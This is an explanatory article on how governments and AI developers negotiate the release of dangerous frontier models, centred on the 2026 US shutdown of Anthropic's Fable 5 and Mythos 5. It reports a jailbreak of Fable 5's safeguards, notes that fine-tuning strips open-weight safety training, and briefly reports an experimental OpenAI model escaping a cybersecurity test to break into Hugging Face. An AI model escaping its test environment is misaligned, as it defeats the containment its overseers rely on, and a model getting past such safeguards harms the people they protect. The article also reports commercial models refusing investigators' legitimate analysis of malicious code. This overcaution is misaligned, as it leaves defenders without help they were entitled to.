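# Negotiating the release of dangerous frontier AI models between governments and developers under time pressure

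## Background: what releasing a model means and who decides

Negotiations over the release of a dangerous AI model are talks between the company that trained it and one or more governments about who may use it, and from when. They concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. Such talks had few precedents before 2026, when several companies finished models that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software with little human help. The parties rarely have long to negotiate, because the developer loses revenue every week the model stays unsold and a competitor may release an equivalent within months.

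### One model, released in steps

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, went through most forms of release. Like other large language models, it consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion of them. Producing a model's weights can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying them costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

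A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. With hosted access, users send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. Trusted-partner access is hosted access for named organisations only. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call this "open source", but the term is loose because the training data and code usually stay private.

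In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps, each with its own conditions. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got the model first, in controlled settings, followed by wider hosted access and then the weights, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, so this is partly the company's own account. Gabriel Wagner, a Concordia researcher, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights, eWeek reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

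The delay resulted from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with harmful tasks. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about finding known software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just above the best closed American models in Z.ai's comparison. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets from a flaw towards a working attack, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but well behind the leading American models. Z.ai had trained the model on hacking exercises, but its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that this skill developed faster than the company expected. If a developer can misjudge the size of such a jump, a government may hear of it only shortly before the planned release date.

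Z.ai also added safeguards, measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or block its harmful answers. Some are trained into the model's weights, such as teaching it to refuse. Others run on the developer's computers: filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans. When a developer publishes the weights, only the safeguards trained into them are included.

### What a developer can take back

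A developer that hosts its model keeps control of it after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the operator can still do: monitor use, slow it down, revoke it, repair the model or retire it. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after releasing the weights. The model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. Tests of the original model do not establish how these versions behave.

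Removing the safeguards is fairly easy. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Some methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. With enough such retraining, anyone can undo any model's safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so the practical aim is to make the work laborious. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards. But filtering has to happen before training, so it is too late once a government is negotiating over a finished model.

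This changes what the parties can settle quickly. Even if they disagree about the danger, they can agree to give twenty companies hosted access for a month and then reconsider, because they can end that access and a mistake would expose them for only a month. They cannot test publication this way, because a published model cannot be withdrawn. Holding back keeps both options open for as long as nobody else publishes a similar model.

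Controls on hosted models can also fail. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. A closed model's weights could in principle also be stolen, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed public case was known as of December 2025. A developer can shut off unauthorised access to a hosted model, but theft of the weights has much the same result as publishing them, without the chance to prepare.

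### Who controls what

The developer holds the weights, so it chooses when to release a model, who can use it and what safeguards to apply. It usually knows more than anyone else about what the model can do. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic decided alone to keep Mythos Preview off the general market, and Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no government could have stopped it from releasing the model. That claim soon came into doubt when, on 12 June, the White House applied export controls, which require a licence before a technology may pass to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew two models.

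The developer's home government therefore has the most direct power over it. That government can also act through the developer's suppliers, because a handful of firms make the specialised chips and a small number of cloud companies supply most of the computing built on them. Cloud companies are a party in their own right, since users lose access to a hosted model if the computers running it are shut off. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub matter after a model's weights are published. They can take down copies, which deters many casual wrongdoers but does little to stop a determined one who can find the file elsewhere.

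Allied governments mostly want access to the models. They can set conditions for their own markets, as the European Union does in its AI Act, and some have testing skills that a developer or another government may value. But their dependence on American models weakens their position. The June withdrawal showed them that Washington could cut off these models at will, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) suggests that some may turn to Chinese models instead.

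Each rival government has a great deal of say over its own developers but none over foreign ones. An American order does not bind Chinese companies such as Z.ai or Moonshot, which makes the open-weight model Kimi K3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models and accepts that it would work only if it were global, including China.

Developers close behind also affect the decision, though they may not take part in the negotiations. They determine the lead, which is the time until someone else makes an equivalent model available, and so they limit the value of any promise to withhold a model. AISI found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates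 that the gap in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026. These are averages for open models as a group. AISI warns that its figure does not predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps of April 2026, and a closed competitor could release an equivalent model before any open developer does.

### The case for withholding and the case for publishing

Most arguments for withholding a model are about time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare. Anthropic used Mythos Preview this way by giving it to companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could find and repair their own flaws before attackers had the same tool. The window has to last until users have received the repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a report from October 2026 in which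 GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

The other worry is misuse, and Amodei's sharpest example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from easily obtained materials, while defence against the virus would take years. If that is right, a head start of a few months would do little good against this threat, and the case for withholding a model has to rest on keeping the capability scarce for much longer. Amodei considers models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and thinks decisions about the rest should depend on testing. He does not conclude that governments should ban open weights, and hardly anyone publicly argues for a general ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* looked for the leader of the side favouring a ban and found nobody who admitted to leading it.

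The case for publishing has far more signatories. Microsoft's industry letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), was signed by Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and many smaller firms. The signatories concede that published weights leave the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength.

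This claim has a real incident behind it, which Hall recounts in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during the summer, the company's investigators turned to American commercial models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The incident only partly supports the letter's argument. The American models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and trusted-partner access without those refusals would also have solved the problem. But that access would have had to be in place beforehand, and defenders nobody had thought to list would still not have had it.

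The letter's other main argument is that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in few hands. The Stimson Center shares this concern about concentrated power and extends it to government, since officials who can restrict a model for safety can also use that power to punish a company they dislike. Both sides have commercial interests. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of rules that protect the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Several of the letter's signatories, meanwhile, sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on. OpenAI appears on both sides, alongside Anthropic in the Axios article of 22 July and as a signatory of the letter.

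Perhaps the hardest argument for governments to answer is that someone else will publish anyway. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. The strength of this argument depends on who those users are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model in which each group of users finds a substitute for the withheld AI model at a random time, at a rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after $t$ years is therefore $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the AI model is worth $q$ to that group, publishing it now adds $q e^{-\lambda t}$ to the group's expected capability at time $t$.

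Commey's baseline rates, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders. At these rates, publication has added about $0.39q$ for the attackers and $0.50q$ for the defenders after one year, so withholding would have deprived the defenders of more. But amateurs with no other route to the capability gain nearly the whole of $q$, and nobody can undo the release. With these effects included, each of the four policies that Commey compares, from controlled access to almost unrestricted publication, is best under some assumptions.

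The same model is useful for judging a short delay like Z.ai's. Giving defenders an AI model early gives them an exclusive head start only if they put it to use before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If a partner needs a month on average and attackers find a substitute at Commey's rate, the partner has about a 36% chance of being ready in time with a two-week window and about an 89% chance with a ninety-day window.

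Developers have used delay in this way before. OpenAI was concerned about misuse of its language model GPT-2, so it published the model in four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019. Commey calls this the standard example of using time as an instrument of release policy. Z.ai instead gradually expanded the group of users with access, but both developers eventually made the full weights public.

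### Main events of 2026

The dates from April to 12 June, apart from the Beijing meeting, follow the Stimson Center's account.

- **April:** Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it only to selected companies.
- **May:** Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- **2 June:** A US executive order sets up a cybersecurity clearinghouse, through which federal agencies can screen certain frontier models in the month before their release.
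- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to the public.
- **12 June:** The White House puts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, and Anthropic takes both offline.
- **July:** An experimental OpenAI model escapes a cybersecurity test and breaks into Hugging Face.
- **24 July:** Technology companies publish their letter in defence of open weights.
- **27 July:** Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3, and Amodei answers the letter.
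- **14 August:** Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and opens it to security partners; the weights follow after two weeks of testing.
- **September:** Trump and Xi meet in the United States, which announces a dialogue with China on AI.
- **November:** Concordia AI and Z.ai publish their framework for managing the risks of open-weight models.

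## June 2026: the United States orders Anthropic to withdraw two models

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so that evening it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The United States had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The two sides then took eighteen days to agree on how the models could return.

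### A dispute already under way

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, the programme that had been giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview since April. When a user asks Fable 5 certain questions about hacking or biology, the system passes them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

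Relations between the company and the administration were already poor. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

Project Glasswing then caused a second quarrel. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs it partly from Washington Post reporting. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, many of them overseas, and the government approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and Anthropic cut off its access at the government's request. SK Telecom, which some outlets named as the company, denied any such link.

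According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, as Gizmodo pointed out in *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, and the paper's account makes Amazon's role look smaller. But the White House gave Axios a similar account for *They screwed us* (2026), saying it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over the same telecoms company. So the administration already had export controls in mind before anyone reported a problem with Fable 5.

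### From the launch to the shutdown

The report came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that the hacking skills of every developer's frontier models worried him, Herrera and Nolan report. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

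Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. in Washington the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still online when the deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before the company could provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Export lawyers doubted that the law covered hosted models, but Anthropic took both offline by about 10 p.m. and disputed the order afterwards.

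Amodei seems to have understood the letter's full effect only after reading it. He called Lutnick back that night, having realised that the models would have to come down for everyone, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick had formally restricted only foreigners, but he wanted the models withdrawn, and export control was the power he had available.

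### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had not been told earlier of a threat to national security. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before its release.

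These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic had known about the jailbreak since Amazon reported it, and discussed it with officials for much of Friday morning. Anthropic may well have taken the discussion for an argument about a minor fault, while the officials thought they were giving it a last chance. Sources still disagree about whether the company refused to act. One source familiar with the administration's thinking described its opening position to Axios as "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

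Anthropic also had little evidence to respond to. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had seen a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order.

Officials gave different reasons to different people. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A person familiar with the matter described a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026).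 Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

These reasons call for different remedies. A developer can respond to a jailbreak with better filters and to a leak to foreign spies with stricter checks on customers, but the government mostly needs time to make its own repairs. Anthropic could not tell which remedy would allow it to restore its models.

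In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, S&P Global (2026) reported. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday, so if officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon's call, they had about a day to evaluate it. Kessler referred questions about the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review.

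The published evidence on the jailbreak's severity favours Anthropic. The company said that Amazon's technique had found a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, including the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it had briefed, so it warrants some caution.

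In response, one official told Axios that officials did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On this view, a jailbreak matters more when the underlying model is more dangerous, even if the first person to find it extracts little.

This view has some merit, because a narrow jailbreak may be a step towards a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking skills. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that on launch day a senior tester at AISI announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually, and it relied on monitoring to catch the attackers when that happened. So the two sides disagreed about how much a narrow jailbreak should raise the estimated likelihood of a universal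 one, which neither could have measured that Friday afternoon.

### Eighteen days of talks

Amodei spent the weekend on the phone without success, while Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington. On Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, attended, and Lutnick reportedly joined parts of the talks remotely from the G7 summit in France. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, and many AI security experts know of no way to build them.

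The talks seem to have moved once the parties dropped this demand and began to ask how bad a given jailbreak is. By 18 June, Politico reported, they were working on a deal that would restore access and include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger. Anthropic later published a draft with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
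- how many kinds of harmful task it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

No developer can promise that its model will never be jailbroken, so a negotiation over that promise cannot make progress. Testers can at least estimate the four quantities in the draft, and a developer can try to reduce them.

A change of negotiators probably also helped. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, could go through in detail with government specialists how the models behave under stress. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei had taken a hands-off role, which reduced friction. One of Axios' sources disagreed and said Amodei was involved throughout.

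Anthropic's engineers came to Washington to show that they had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged their changes inadequate, and the engineers made more. At least five parts of the government joined the technical discussions, and the agency heads gave their approval one after another.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the permission extended to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had more safeguards, but the government knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5.

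On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. Anthropic reported that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers bear part of the cost. The company made four commitments to the government as well:

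- early access for government testers to major new models and their safeguards
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

It is hard to tell how much of this was new. According to Anthropic, the commitments combine new proposals with existing work, and it had been cooperating with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Its clearest concession was to tighten safeguards that it had publicly defended as sufficient.

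The government gave up the licence requirement and settled for safeguards that work almost all the time. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the Commerce Department can still pull back access when it sees fit. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not come forward voluntarily.

Anthropic had a much worse fallback than the administration if they reached no agreement. Its best product would stay off the market while competitors kept selling theirs and Anthropic prepared to offer shares to the public. The administration would keep the models offline, as it had originally wanted, and most of the harm would fall on users and allied governments. It is therefore a little surprising that Anthropic got its models back within three weeks, on terms it could accept.

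### Britain and the European Union try to regain access

Allied governments had no part in the decision. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt Britain, and that an anonymous source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance". Britain got no exemption. Officials in Washington indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for one ally, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and they later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 for everyone.

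An exemption might not have achieved much. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it could not easily restore Fable 5 to British users alone. The company had also withdrawn the model from Americans, although the order did not require that. A request for Mythos 5 on behalf of a short list of British organisations would have been easier to carry out, since the American exception of 26 June took that form.

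British politicians complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost their tools overnight. Few of them can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been available for three days, but they had no notice and no date for its return. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, concluded that Britain needed more AI capability of its own.

The European Union lost the prospect of access to Mythos. Anthropic had met the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA would have been the first EU body to get it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The offer depended on arrangements for secure access, which the two sides were still discussing in early June, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

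The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the partners that lost existing access without notice. This appears to be wrong about ENISA, since Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency had no active access. Other members of Project Glasswing outside the United States did lose access, and they too heard nothing about when it would return.

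After 12 June Anthropic could no longer deliver what it had offered, so the Commission also had to negotiate with the White House. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The EU had little to bargain with. When the controls ended, it was still seeking access to Mythos through Anthropic. It also had a delegation in the United States to plan a wider dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier told Axios in advance that the EU's own legislation was "not up for negotiation".

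ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The agency may use the model only for defence and does not have the newer Mythos 5.1, Techzine reported. The American order accounts for eighteen days of the delay. After 30 June no licence requirement prevented access, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners to admit, and it had its own terms to settle with the EU. By comparison, OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it.

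Britain's position got worse. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not give AISI access to the model before releasing it in September, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

Other allies mostly drew lessons about dependence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody's done anything wrong" but that it would be wrong not to diversify, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Leaders at the G7 summit discussed a scheme to give trusted partner countries access. The law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, warned against reading the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The evidence supports him, since Lutnick was trying to take the models away from everyone. But the motive makes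 little practical difference to a foreign government planning its hospitals or cyber defence.

### What the deadline did

The deadline and the letter got the models offline within a day. Officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, but security experts told the Financial Times that such a fix would take weeks of research and that new jailbreaks could still follow. The deadline was therefore a poor way to reach an agreement, because withdrawal was the only option Anthropic could have carried out in 90 minutes.

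Several facts that could have changed the outcome were missing. Perhaps the most important was whether withdrawing Fable 5 would deny attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic named one comparable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on the night of the shutdown, but published its full comparison only on 30 June. It is also unclear what officials knew about actual misuse. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on. Amodei did not know until he had the letter that a rule about foreigners would mean a shutdown for everyone.

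Some fairly obvious compromises do not appear in any of the published accounts of that Friday. Anthropic could have left Mythos 5 running for vetted American defenders, as the government allowed two weeks later. It might have made Fable 5's filters stricter for a few days and accepted more complaints from users. The parties could have agreed to a standstill, a short promise not to widen access while they talked. Officials did ask for a pause, but no account mentions an end date or a test the models would have to pass. Anthropic had reason to fear an open-ended pause because it believed the same standard would "essentially halt" new releases by every frontier developer.

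The people consulted were mostly those who could already call an official directly. Amazon and at least five other companies reached senior officials within a day. No account of the decision mentions AISI, which had tested the same safeguards and could have offered a second opinion. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, did not have to approve a letter of this kind. There is also no sign that anyone represented American exporters.

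Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, recognises that last gap from experience. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance, and he had to push the White House to discuss the commercial damage when it was talking only about national security. European distrust of American technology outlasted the reforms that followed, and he expects the Anthropic order to add to it.

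Much of the other criticism concerns the use of export control. Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because it cut off allies just when they were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the order as a "standardless export letter" that rested on contested technical facts. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) found the government's unpredictability itself harmful to security and investment. Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, said that developers may now tell the government less about their models, which may be the most damaging consequence for later negotiations. Investors and partners may also hesitate to share information with the government, having seen what Jassy's call led to.

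Other critics suspected that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, asked why Americans could safely use a model that was too dangerous for any foreigner. Lutnick's reply to Amodei largely answers that question, since he did not intend Americans to keep the model either. Later in June the administration also pressed OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, which suggests it was not simply singling out Anthropic. But the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked the order to his own quarrel with Anthropic, which made Sacks's denials harder to believe.

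The case for acting fast is stronger than most of these commentators acknowledge. Officials had heard from one of Anthropic's largest investors that people could get past the safeguards on a model open to hundreds of millions of users. They could not be sure how far the problem went, and a weekend was coming. Anthropic hosted the models and later restored them, but nobody could have reversed a successful attack on a bank or a power grid in the same way.

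Anthropic had also spent two months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so it bears some responsibility for any overreaction, as Albergotti argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). The order led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards and promise government testers earlier access.

That defence justifies taking Fable 5 offline for a few days while somebody checked Amazon's report against other models. It is a much weaker reason for keeping American defenders from Mythos 5 for two weeks, or for leaving Anthropic to work out what it had to prove. Lutnick could have named the concern in his letter, set a date for review and stated the test the models had to pass. The models would still have gone offline that night, but Anthropic's engineers would have known what to work on the next morning.

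## Establishing what the model can do and how much time there is

For much of June, Anthropic and the US government argued about terms while disagreeing about whether a jailbroken Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. Testers can at least partly answer that question. Parties to a negotiation like this one need that answer and an estimate of how many weeks they have, because almost every term they might discuss depends on one or the other.

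### Who can test a model before release

In the United States, most of the expertise is in CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with it in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so every major American developer now takes part voluntarily, and CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. But CAISI cannot stop a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Washington, where the people who know how to test frontier models have little power and the agencies with power mostly lack that skill.

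The executive order of 2 June gave the NSA a larger role. Its director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Fortune (2026). Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to those models before release, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA would like to see "all" models, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

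The order mainly concerns hacking. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories test models for nuclear weapons risks, and have assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.

Britain's AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and publishes more of its methods than the American agencies do. It still depends on developers' goodwill, as the release of Mythos 5.1 showed.

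Asia Society judges that China has many ministries and security agencies with an interest in AI but no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. Z.ai acted on self-reported evaluations when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights. A foreign government worried about a Chinese model may therefore have to test it from outside after the developer announces it, as Britain and the United States did in July with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

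### What a test needs

Testers want a version of the model that does not refuse requests, so they can find out what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards. CAISI's agreements allow developers to supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

Testers of a foreign model are limited by the access they can get. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes its narrow selection of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". The two institutes did not elaborate, though a government has an obvious reason not to send its private test questions to a foreign developer's computers.

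They published their results a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it was due to release the weights. In that week they ran ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. They also ran the model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. AISI put the cost of one attempt on that network at roughly $85 with a leading closed model from the previous winter and $46 with GLM-5.2, so computing is not the main obstacle to doing more tests. Specialists who can build a realistic network and get the best out of an unfamiliar model within days are probably much scarcer.

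Secrecy adds another difficulty, because the American tests for covered models may be classified. Publishing the thresholds could reveal what the government's own hackers can and cannot do. That concern is reasonable, but a developer may then be told that its model is too dangerous without learning what would make it safe enough. Fortune reported in August that the administration had no plans to publish the wider framework either. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more generally to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence" in such matters.

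The nuclear tests suggest a way around some of these problems. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration jointly developed classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The classified material stayed secret, but the company learned enough to build a safeguard. This required an established relationship, which a government cannot build in the two weeks before a release.

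### What a result can and cannot show

The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much a week of testing can establish. On ExploitBench, the model never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI judged the model significantly below the frontier, but concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it access.

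A success like that is much better evidence than a failure. Even if a model failed all 41 tasks, its true success rate could be as high as about 7%, assuming the tasks were equally hard, and an attacker can try far more than 41 times. Testers may also not have got the best out of the model. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models in its own comparison and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When a model stalls halfway through a network, testers cannot always tell whether it lacks the hacking skill or loses track of what it is doing in a long task. Better software around the model might fix the second problem.

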